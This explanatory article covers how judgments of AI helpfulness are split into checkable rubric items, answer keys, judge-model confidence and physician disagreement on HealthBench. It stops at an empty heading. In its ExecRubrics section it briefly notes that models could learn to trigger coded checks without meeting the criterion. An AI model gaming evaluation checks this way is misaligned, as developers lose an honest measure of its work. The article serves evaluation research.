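# Splitting judgments of AI helpfulness and quality into checkable rubric items

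## Overall judgments, rubric items and why an answer key matters

In AI evaluation, a rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater uses to grade an answer. The rater may be a person or a second language model, called a judge model. Rubrics come from education, and over the last few years AI researchers have adopted them as an alternative to asking for one overall judgment, such as a helpfulness score or a choice of the better of two answers.

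Splitting a judgment into a list of criteria also makes it possible to check the rater. Some criteria have an answer that a third party can look up or count, while others depend on what a person thinks is good or fitting. For the first kind, the third party can mark the rater's verdicts right or wrong, then test whether the rater is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its mistaken ones. This isn't possible with the overall question "how helpful is this?" because it has no answer key.

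### Where the verdicts go

Developers depend on raters because programs can check only some of the work people ask AI systems to do. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or run code to test whether it works, but it can't check a letter or a piece of advice in these ways.

Raters can be used to measure how well models perform. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model's main score was how often its work beat or matched a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the models tested, at 47.6%.

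The other use is training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators first compare pairs of responses and indicate which they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The language model learns to produce whatever the annotators rewarded, including things they rewarded by mistake. An early and influential example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), relied on about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

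Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so judge models now give many of them. Researchers usually decide whether a judge model is good enough by checking how often it agrees with people. The GDPval team trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they don't show who was right when two experts disagreed.

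### Scores, preferences and items

Suppose a tenant has moved out and the landlord is withholding the deposit. The tenant gives an AI system the tenancy agreement and asks for advice on getting the money back, in under 200 words and with a draft letter. A rater then has to judge the system's answer.

The rater could give the answer a score, say 7 out of 10, or see two answers and pick the better one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call these single output grading and pairwise comparison. When the question concerns the answer as a whole, both yield an overall judgment. Scores are unsteady. In an experiment reported in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models scored responses to 5,000 prompts. The scores changed with the random seed, the number that fixes a model's chance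 choices, and they bunched near the top of the scale. A preference needs no scale, but it doesn't measure anything the two answers share, so the rater still picks one even if both give the tenant the wrong deadline.

A rubric for the same request might have five items, each a question with a yes or no answer:

1. Does the answer state the repayment deadline given in the agreement?
2. Is it under 200 words?
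3. Does it include a draft letter?
4. Does it propose a step in proportion to the sum at stake?
5. Is it firm without provoking the landlord?

Anyone can answer item 1 by opening the agreement, item 2 by counting, and item 3 at a glance. These items are checkable, meaning that somebody can establish the answer without relying on the rater under test. The established answers make up the answer key. Items 4 and 5 are value items, which two careful people can answer differently even when both understand the letter. They might disagree, for example, about whether a formal threat of court action is proportionate when the landlord is holding back a few hundred pounds.

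Lists like this one have become common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and tabulates 28 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) that use rubrics, in areas from medicine and law to audio editing. Only one scores answers holistically, with a single overall judgment. Experts wrote the criteria for half of them without help from language models. The largest expert effort in the table is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations, or roughly ten per conversation. PaperBench splits reproducing machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately scored items, so that partial success earns partial credit.

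Rubrics have entered training as well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic recipe. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, a rater scores each criterion $c_k$, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s$ is the score on it. Say the deadline item carries a weight of 3 and the other four items a weight of 1 each. An answer that fails only on the deadline then earns 4 points out of 7, and a developer can see where the other three went. An ordinary reward model would return one number with no such breakdown. The attraction for developers is reach: with a rubric they can apply reinforcement learning to long-form writing or medical consultation, where no program can check the result.

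The yes-or-no form can make an item look more checkable than it is. Chen and colleagues make verifiability one of the defining properties of a rubric, meaning that criteria are designed for independent and reproducible evaluation. As an example of subjective judgment made verifiable by program, they cite a scheme that divides the beauty of videos into three dimensions and 15 criteria. Calling this verifiable seems generous. Fifteen narrow questions about beauty may well get more consistent verdicts than one broad question, but they still have no answer key. Item 5 in the tenant's rubric has the same form as item 2, but counting can't settle it.

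### What it means to know when one is right

A rater can report its confidence along with its verdict, usually as a probability that the verdict is correct. Psychologists treat these confidence reports as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways in which confidence can be good. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct verdicts. If a rater is well calibrated, three quarters of the verdicts it gives at 75% confidence should be correct.

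Confidence reports can have perfect sensitivity and terrible calibration, or the reverse. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. The calibration is terrible because the person is almost certain of false answers, but the sensitivity is perfect because anyone who knows the pattern can pick out every error. For the reverse case, suppose a judge model checks the deadline item on 100 answers to tenants and gets 80 right, reporting 80% confidence each time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 mistakes.

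Anyone with limited time to check needs to find those 20 mistakes. Servajean and Servajean point out that people could reserve their checking for the outputs that a system flags as unreliable. Some arrangements already work this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the researchers accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above a chosen threshold and sent the remaining cases to human raters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap judge model that decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the others to a stronger, more expensive model. Both arrangements depend on sensitivity. If a rater is as confident when wrong as when right, its mistakes go through unexamined, and the extra checking goes to cases that need it no more than the rest.

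There is good reason to test this rather than assume it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also reports that on prose with no reference answer, every judge model tested performed close to chance and was still confident. People can do badly too. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts gave 384 ratings and scored their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were correct and 3.46 when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance (correlation 0.056). Less experienced raters showed a slightly larger gap, 3.58 against 3.40, which was statistically detectable over 2,530 ratings but of little practical use. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed evidence for language models in general. Some experiments show behaviour that resembles self-monitoring, while other studies conclude that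 models remain far from giving confidence judgments that work.

Every figure of this kind requires an answer key. To compare confidence on correct verdicts with confidence on wrong ones, someone must first use the key to sort the verdicts into those two groups. M-ratio, a more refined measure, needs a key too. It divides meta-d', which measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, by d', which measures how good the rater is at the task itself. Setting a threshold also requires an answer key. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a method for keeping a judge model's error rate below a chosen limit by letting it decline uncertain cases, and the method starts with examples on which people have already recorded whether each answer is correct.

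### Why "how helpful is this?" supplies no mark

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If three such annotators read answers to the tenant, the first would prefer the answer that explains how deposits work, the second the one that reassures a worried person, and the third the one with a letter ready to send. All three may be 95% confident and correct about what they were judging, so there is no sensible way to mark two of them wrong.

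Asking the same people again doesn't help either, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same verdicts next month and pass a consistency test. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful, and later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Some of that disagreement must have come from carelessness and some probably came from different ideas of helpfulness, but the agreement rate can't show how much came from each.

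Evaluators can make an answer key by collecting several human ratings of each case and treating the most common one as correct. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating a gold label, and they accept the practice where each case has a single correct rating, but often there is more than one. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and using a gold label then means counting a defensible verdict as an error. In an experiment on rating the toxicity of online comments, Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models as judges. The judge that looked best by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a procedure that allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

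The majority vote has another defect as the answer key for a test of self-knowledge, because a rater who is confident in a minority reading of "helpful" will score as overconfident, however well they apply that reading. The test measures how well raters predict the majority, not whether they know when they are right. Predicting the majority is a real skill, and it may be the one that matters to a company that wants to please most of its users. The majority verdict can also depend on which raters are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two existing datasets, the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

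Overall judgments still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, and hardly anyone would call an answer helpful if it sent the tenant to the wrong landlord. The lack of an answer key matters most in close cases, where it would also be most useful to know how far to trust the rater.

### What the split opens to audit

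An overall verdict can hide factual errors. In the Anthropic project, the instructions told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A link can be checked in seconds, but a judgment of "more helpful" doesn't record whether it works. A separate item, "Do all the links work?", would have had an answer key, so researchers could have asked each worker for a verdict and a confidence level and marked the results.

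The tenant's first three items can be treated the same way. An audit of such items can at least show how often the rater's verdicts are correct and whether its confidence drops when they are wrong. It is less clear how far the result applies beyond the audited items. A judge model that is bad at counting words might report low confidence in its counts, yet remain confident when it misjudges the tone of a letter.

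The second question concerns the residual, which is the part of an overall judgment that the checkable items do not settle and no such audit can cover. For the tenant, it includes proportion and firmness (items 4 and 5). It also includes anything nobody thought to list, perhaps whether a nervous person would dare to send the letter. Weighing the items against each other is part of it too, since the agreement has no rule for how much a missed deadline should count against a well-judged tone. The residual can be large even in professional work. The experts in GDPval often considered structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness, and two answers that tie on every checkable item can still differ in all three.

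## Writing the items

A rubric writer usually begins with loose notes on what a good answer must do. For the tenant's request, the notes might read:

- accurate and clear about the deadline
- under 200 words
- includes a letter
- gives the tenant something to send
- cites the relevant law
- gets the landlord to pay
- right tone

A rater could mark very few of these as they stand. Turning them into the five questions of the tenant's rubric takes several steps, and the choices made in those steps affect what the rubric measures.

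### From notes to questions

The writer first has to decide whether the list is complete, because users leave much of what they need unsaid. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write a rubric for each of 1,147 test cases, each consisting of a request and two answers. The experts included unstated needs, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. They wrote without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the list to one they already liked. Two annotators wrote separate lists for each case, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only essential items that both supported. Most of the final lists had four to six items.

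The deadline is an unstated need of this kind, because advice on recovering a deposit isn't much use without it. The tenant didn't ask for legal citations either, but a good answer can do without them, so the writer should delete that note. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, call such an item rigid, meaning stricter than the request. Rigidity is one of nine faults in their classification, which they built from expert criticisms of 85 rubrics.

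Sometimes a good answer has to say that information is missing. One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the experts' rubric required the answer to ask for one. A model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, and an answer that made up a rate of 3% passed. Similarly, if the agreement sets no deadline, the tenant's item "Does the answer state the repayment deadline given in the agreement?" would penalise an answer that says so.

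Next, the writer splits any note that contains more than one requirement. The worst on the list is "Accurate and clear about the deadline", which is non-atomic, subjective and ungrounded in the terms of Aich and colleagues. It is non-atomic because neither yes nor no fits an answer that gives the right deadline in a muddled sentence. It is subjective because "clear" is a matter of taste, and ungrounded because "accurate" doesn't specify what to check the deadline against. The writer instead asks whether the answer states the deadline given in the agreement, and attaches the clause that contains it. Clarity could be a separate item, but the tenant's rubric doesn't include one, so it is left in the residual.

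Each item must also be a question about the text. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a rater can judge a criterion from the request, the answer and any documents supplied with them. "Gets the landlord to pay" fails that test because a rater can't tell from the letter whether the landlord will pay. "Does it propose a step in proportion to the sum at stake?" is about the nearest question that a rater could answer, though people will still disagree about it. An item on the 200-word limit has to say whether the letter counts towards the total, because otherwise two raters can both count correctly and give different verdicts.

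The next step is to look for items that overlap. "Includes a letter" and "gives the tenant something to send" are the same requirement, so keeping both would count it twice. To test for overlap, Aich and colleagues suggest removing one item and seeing whether anything goes unevaluated. Items that merely depend on each other can stay. "Does the letter name the sum owed?" can't get a yes unless there is a letter, but it adds another requirement.

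Finally, the writer sorts the items into fact (the deadline), instruction (the word limit and the letter) and value (proportion and firmness). The category should depend on how someone would decide whether the response meets the item, regardless of where the item came from. If the tenant had asked for a polite letter, "Is the letter polite?" would still be a value item, even though it came from an instruction.

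### Counting the items met

An early standard measure for such lists came from Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*. They called it the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), and it is the share of all items that a model's answers meet:

$$\mathrm{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of items for request $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model that meets four of the tenant's five items and all three items of another request scores 7/8.

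The benchmark had 500 requests and 2,250 items. One expert wrote each request and its items, and another checked them. The marking was strict. If a request called for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one review ran to two sentences, the response failed that item. But one of the older, easier requests called for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its items was whether the questionnaire was helpful. Qin and colleagues remarked that it is hard to agree on what "helpful" means there.

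*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) still uses the ratio, applying it to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, for which GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 items. The researchers then removed the 34.9% of items that all 16 tested models passed, that all 16 failed, that the two best models failed and the worst passed, or whose verdict changed when the judge ran again. On the remaining items, three judge models ranked all 16 models in the same order. When the same judges gave overall scores instead, the two that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks.

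The agreement is perfect partly because the researchers picked the items using the same judges' verdicts on the same models. But the judges agreed on at least 14 of the 16 ranks before any filtering, so most of the improvement came from asking yes/no questions. The agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right, because all three judges used the same list and a bad item would have skewed all three rankings.

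### Where the items come from

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, sort methods of generating items into five types. Two produce a new list for each request, either from the request alone or by contrasting better and worse answers to it. The other three produce one list for a whole collection of tasks, by breaking down experts' broad headings, generalising from reviewers' comments, or drawing on sessions in which people and models think aloud while evaluating.

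Expert-written items are expensive, but the evidence so far suggests they are worth it. Zhang and colleagues had judge models pick the better answer in test cases. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it had written itself, and 82.9% with the experts' rubric. Expert rubrics beat the models' own by about 26 points across seven models. The researchers made the cases hard by favouring ones where, for example, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Extra computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

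Zhang and colleagues also matched generated items against the experts' lists. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' items, and 54% to 76% of the items they generated matched nothing on those lists. The researchers call the unmatched share a hallucination rate, which seems too strong because the reviewer had cut the expert lists down to essentials, so even a sensible extra item would count as a hallucination. The gap in accuracy is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

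Models write better rubrics in some settings when they can see answers first. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rubric, with GPT-4o as both writer and judge. It used JudgeBench (difficult questions in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and coding) and PPE (human preferences from an online chatbot comparison site). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better answer.

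| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Recursive split and filter | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A rubric written from the request alone was worse than no rubric. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which starts with eight sample answers and a first set of items. If more than two of the answers meet an item, a model splits it into narrower ones. Suppose all eight answers to the tenant include a letter. The item "Does it include a draft letter?" then doesn't distinguish between them, so the model might replace it with "Does the letter name the sum owed?" and "Does it set a date for payment?" One filter then drops items that overlap with others, and a second drops items that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals,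 when the average list has grown from 7.4 items to about 20.

The second filter could throw out good items because it relies on the stronger model being better on every point. A strong model might well write 300 words where a weak one writes 150, and the filter could then remove the tenant's word limit.

Later results are mixed. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested an equal-weight version of the split-and-filter method with different models. It averaged 71.6%, against 71.1% for asking a model for a rubric. The method did better on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but worse on chat and, by nearly ten points, on safety. The chat results probably matter more for judging helpfulness. In a small comparison by Zhou and Tan, a list written from the request alone scored the preferred answer higher in 75 of 100 preference pairs, against 70 for a contrastive list, which is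 written after looking at answers.

Another approach is to extract the items from people's past choices. Roy and colleagues had a model list the main differences between the preferred and rejected answers in each of 1,000 pairs, then merged similar criteria. In one dataset this cut 3,151 candidates to 711, from which they selected 20. Their first selection favoured criteria on which the two answers often differed, regardless of which answer did better. Length, for example, distinguishes many pairs, but the longer answer is preferred only about half the time. When they kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually did better, judges' accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. Items extracted this way will also reflect people's mistakes. For example, if annotators reward answers for links that don't work, "Does it contain links?" will look like a good criterion.

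### How much the items decide

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge model is to blame when its grading seems too harsh or too lenient. They graded the same work while varying the content of the rubric, the number of checks (their word for items), the format and the judge. The work consisted of security reports on 12 invented cloud-computing setups, each with two planted weaknesses that a report had to mention, such as payroll files that anyone on the internet could read. There were 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, and a report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check.

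The three judge models passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports when they used six hand-written checks, but only 0% to 4.2% when they used twelve checks generated by Claude Opus 5.5. Format made little difference here, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed 97.9% when it read the hand-written checks as a single paragraph. Sonnet also caught every flawed report with either rubric, so its results differed only on the correct reports. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to turn off public access. This is the same fault as "cites the relevant law" in the tenant's notes.

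The number of checks mattered less than their content. Six hand-written checks caught 100% of flawed reports, up from 52.1% with two, and both sets passed 95.8% of correct reports. The first four generated checks, used alone, passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

The hand-written rubric's near-perfect score isn't surprising, since the researchers wrote it with the planted weaknesses in mind. All three judges were also Claude models, so judges from other developers might differ more. When Sonnet gave one overall verdict per answer on a public dataset, it passed 80.6% of the answers that human annotators considered faithful to their sources. It passed 41.2% when it used ten generic checks, and 75.0% when the same checks were written as a paragraph. Format did matter there, apparently because one borderline point in the paragraph version no longer made an otherwise faithful answer fail.

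Small errors add up quickly when an answer must pass everything. Suppose a rubric has ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of good answers. If the failures are independent, the share of good answers that pass is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the rubric rejects two good answers in five, although no single check looks bad. With 20 checks the share falls to about 36%. If the failures aren't independent, the result for ten checks can lie anywhere between 50%, when no good answer fails more than one check, and 95%, when the same few answers fail all ten. In the security task, multiplying the checks' pass rates within each setup predicted the actual pass rate to within two percentage points. Rubrics that add up points are more forgiving of a single wrong verdict.

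A rubric can have high accuracy while failing most correct reports if the test set contains few of them. One generated rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set where 90% of reports are flawed, its accuracy is $0.1 \times 5.6 + 0.9 \times 98.6$, or about 89%. On an evenly divided set it is 52%, hardly better than guessing.

To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Imagine adding the checks to the rubric one at a time in random order. The verdict on a report flips to "fail" when the first check that it fails arrives, and each of its failed checks is equally likely to be the first. If report $i$ fails the set of checks $F_i$, each check in that set therefore gets a share of

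$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

and every other check gets nothing. A check's shares in rejecting flawed reports add up to its credit, and its shares in rejecting correct ones add up to its blame.

Suppose the tenant's rubric had kept the item on citing the law, and an answer had to pass every item. A bad answer fails on the deadline, the letter and the law, so each of those items gets a third of the credit for correctly rejecting it. A good answer fails only on the law, so that item gets all the blame for wrongly rejecting it. Deleting the item would let the good answer pass, and the bad one would still fail on the other two. The calculation requires a correct pass or fail label for each answer, but not for each item.

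Asking a model to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities made it worse in this study. After four rounds of review by Opus, the share of correct reports that the hand-written rubric passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The exercise was repeated with a rubric that Opus had revised after seeing 36 labelled reports, which included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. During review, Opus deleted that question for nearly every setup, in one case calling it vague. The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught then fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other.

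This complicates the usual advice to write narrow, specific items. "Does the answer avoid any other false statement about the agreement?" is broader than the deadline item, but somebody with the agreement can still answer it, and it covers mistakes the writer didn't think of.

### Testing the rubric itself

Models are poor at judging a rubric by reading it. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked two models which version was better. On rubrics for health questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original 40% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only 15%. When the models compared answers written to fit each version, DeepSeek was right 91% of the time and Gemini 76%. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. Opus named the planted fault 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18%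 of the sound rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric named the planted fault 75.0% of the time.

Several of those measurements concern relevance. One is the content validity ratio, which dates from 1975. Each member of a panel of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential, and if $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

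The score runs from −1 to 1. The deadline item scores 0.6 if four of five experts call it essential, and the item on citing the law scores −0.6 if only one does. In this study, GPT-5.5 played the five experts, so the scores reflect the model's predictions of what experts would consider essential.

A rubric whose items are all relevant can still miss part of the task. To measure coverage, the panel lists the task's objectives, gives each a weight, and rates how relevant each item is to each objective. Coverage is good when the rubric's points are divided among the objectives roughly in proportion to the panel's weights. A rubric for the tenant with four items about the letter and none about the deadline would have poor coverage.

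When Aich and colleagues merged criteria into compound ones, they inflated one of the relevance scores, average weighted relevance, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who trained a rubric generator to maximise that score would get compound items like "accurate and clear about the deadline".

How often the items apply also matters for a rubric meant to serve many requests. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods. On a typical request, 58% of the criteria from their own method applied, compared with 82% for AgentEval and 3% for Auto-Rubric. High applicability can mean that the criteria are generic. AgentEval's criteria applied slightly more often to requests from other datasets than to requests from the dataset they were built for. A rubric with low applicability can still be useful. Judges using Auto-Rubric predicted human preferences 68.7% of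 the time, the best result of the six by a small margin.

The same researchers estimated how many independent dimensions each rubric measures by scoring answers on every criterion and checking how the scores varied together. Criteria whose scores always rise and fall together measure only one dimension. The 20 criteria from their method spanned about 15 dimensions, while Auto-Rubric's 20 spanned 10. Independence also matters when auditing raters, because ten items that depend on the same fact give much less evidence about a rater than ten separate ones.

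It is harder to establish whether an item is needed at all. Yang and colleagues have a model write the best answer it can while violating the criterion, then edit that answer just enough to satisfy it. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. For the tenant, the model would write strong advice that cites no law, add a citation, and compare the two versions. Deleting the relevant passage from a good answer isn't a fair test, because it usually leaves a gap in the answer. A method that combines the editing and deletion tests averaged 79.2% accuracy in predicting the better answer, against 71.1% for simply asking for a rubric. However, the editing test relies on a model's overall judgment of which answer is better, the kind of judgment the items were supposed to replace.

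## Deciding which items have a right answer, and establishing it

An auditor can sort items into fact, instruction and value to see which ones should have a right answer, but somebody still has to establish each answer. A program can settle some items, while others need a document, research, an expert's ruling or a vote. The auditor records an error whenever a rater's verdict differs from the answer key, and how seriously to take that error depends on where the key came from.

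### What can settle an item

A program is the strongest answer key for an item that sets a rule about the text. Once the item defines what to count, including whether "well-kept" is one word or two, the program gives the same total every time. Anyone can inspect how it counted, and a rater who reaches a different verdict has miscounted.

Programs are much less reliable when the code only approximates the item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the VerifyBench benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a response agrees with a reference answer. Half of the responses are correct, so guessing would score 50%. A standard rule-based program scored 66.95% on the easier part of the benchmark. It failed mainly on answers that were algebraically equivalent to the reference but written in another form. An auditor who used this program as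 the answer key would mark raters down for correctly recognising the equivalence.

Turning a value item into code doesn't give it a right answer either. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate criteria such as cogency and emotional appeal into Python functions. On a dataset of arguments, the best set of functions picked the preferred argument 91% of the time, against 76% when a judge model applied the criteria in words. On health conversations, the best set reached only 53%. A 91% scorer is useful, but a rater who disagrees with it about cogency may have read the argument better. Dhole and colleagues warn that coded rules can miss valid ways of meeting a criterion, and that models could learn to trigger the checks without doing what the criterion intends. The code can also contain mistakes, such as a generated function whose stated maximum was 20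 points when its parts added up to 19.

A supplied document can establish a right answer nearly as firmly as a program can. If the tenancy agreement sets a deadline of 14 days, a rater who accepts "within a month" has misread the agreement. That doesn't prove the rater wrong about the legal deadline, since a law might override the clause. The rater also needs the same document as the person who made the answer key. VerifyBench found that withholding the reference answer lowered judge models' accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points, because the models then had to solve each problem themselves.

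When no document supplies the answer, someone has to research it. *Human-AI Complementarity* used three trained fact-checkers per sentence to build its answer key, and it used single sentences because whole responses were harder to label well. An answer marked wrong against this kind of key conflicts with what careful people found, but they may have missed a source, or the facts may have changed since.

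Some items require expertise to interpret the evidence as well as to find it. In expert adjudication, two or more people mark each case independently and another person rules on the disputed ones, as was done for VerifyBench's labels. The ruling is a considered expert interpretation, so a rater's disagreement with it is good evidence of a mistake, but not proof.

A majority vote is the weakest answer key because voters don't have to give reasons. Disagreeing with the majority shows only that a rater's verdict is unusual. A majority vote may still be good evidence on a factual item if the voters are competent and work independently, but on a value item it measures which answer is popular.

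| Answer key | What a mismatch shows | Use in the tenant's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The rater misapplied a written rule | Word limit |
| Supplied document | The rater misread the document | Deadline |
| Research | The verdict conflicts with the evidence found | None of the five; a claim about deposit law would need it |
| Expert adjudication | The verdict conflicts with a reasoned ruling | Borderline draft letters |
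| Majority vote | The verdict is unusual | Proportion and firmness, as a record of opinion only |

A program may misjudge the letter item. For example, a search for "Dear" would miss a letter that opens with the landlord's name. A person can usually decide at a glance, but the writer needs a ruling on what counts as a draft letter for hard cases, such as a template full of blanks or three sentences introduced by "you could write something like this".

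Expertise can't completely settle the last two items. A housing adviser may know how landlords usually respond to a threat of court action, but the tenant has to decide how much conflict a few hundred pounds is worth.

### Where physicians split

Rubric writers can be mistaken about which items are checkable, so it helps to see whether competent people agree on them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, each case being one criterion applied to one answer. Physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of cases, so nearly every split was one against one and a majority vote couldn't have resolved it.

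Whether 22.5% is a lot depends on how often physicians would disagree by chance. Suppose two physicians ignored the answers and each said "met" at random 77% of the time. One would say "met" and the other "not met" in

$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 = 0.354$$

or about 35% of cases. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It compares the actual disagreement with this figure:

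$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} \approx 0.36$$

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. By this measure, the physicians avoided little more than a third of the disagreement that random verdicts would have produced. The calculation is approximate because it pools all the criteria and treats every case as if it had two graders.

Whether a criterion calls for a value judgment says little about whether physicians will disagree on it. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative roughly means calling for a value judgment. The majority vote put about 70% in the normative class, but that figure is uncertain. The models' classifications agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43), and the share classed as normative ranged from 71% to 91% across models. Physicians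 did split more often on the more normative criteria, but a statistical model that included normativity, the length of the criterion and the length of the answer explained only about 1.2% of the variation in whether they split. An auditor who only reads the items will therefore be poor at predicting which ones physicians will disagree on. Everyone can reach the same verdict on a normative criterion when an answer is plainly good or plainly bad.

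Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving a residual of 81.8%. Their model has no term for the case, so the residual includes real differences between the answers, although they interpret it as noise in physicians' judgments. For example, if one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and all the physicians notice, their verdicts on the two answers will differ, and that difference counts toward the residual.

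The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual comes from real differences between answers. With two verdicts per case, kappa is also approximately the share of the variation that lies between cases, about 36%. The other 64% lies between physicians who judged the same case. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of the between-case share, leaving about 21, and the physician accounts for 2.4 points of the within-case share, leaving about 61. These two remainders make up the residual, so about a quarter of the supposed noise is probably real differences between answers.

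The other 61 points are real disagreement, and a few careless graders don't explain it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also couldn't tell how often physicians would contradict their own earlier verdicts, because nobody graded the same case twice.

Graders split more often when information was missing. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the request through a separate group process. Graders split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% where the request was ambiguous or lacked context. This is encouraging because a rubric writer can supply missing context, though not the answer to an open medical question. If the tenant's request doesn't give the sum withheld,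 one rater may assume £80 and another £800 when they judge whether a step is proportionate. However, the labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split.

Some criteria split physicians much more often than others, even though the choice of criterion accounted for only 3.9% of the variation in splits. A small share can reflect sizeable differences between criteria because a single split-or-no-split outcome varies so much by chance. Here it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so one fairly typical criterion might split physicians on 14% of cases and another on 31%. The groups of criteria also differed, from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking more context. An auditor who needs a dependable answer key has good reason to prefer items that split physicians less often.

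### High agreement on lopsided items

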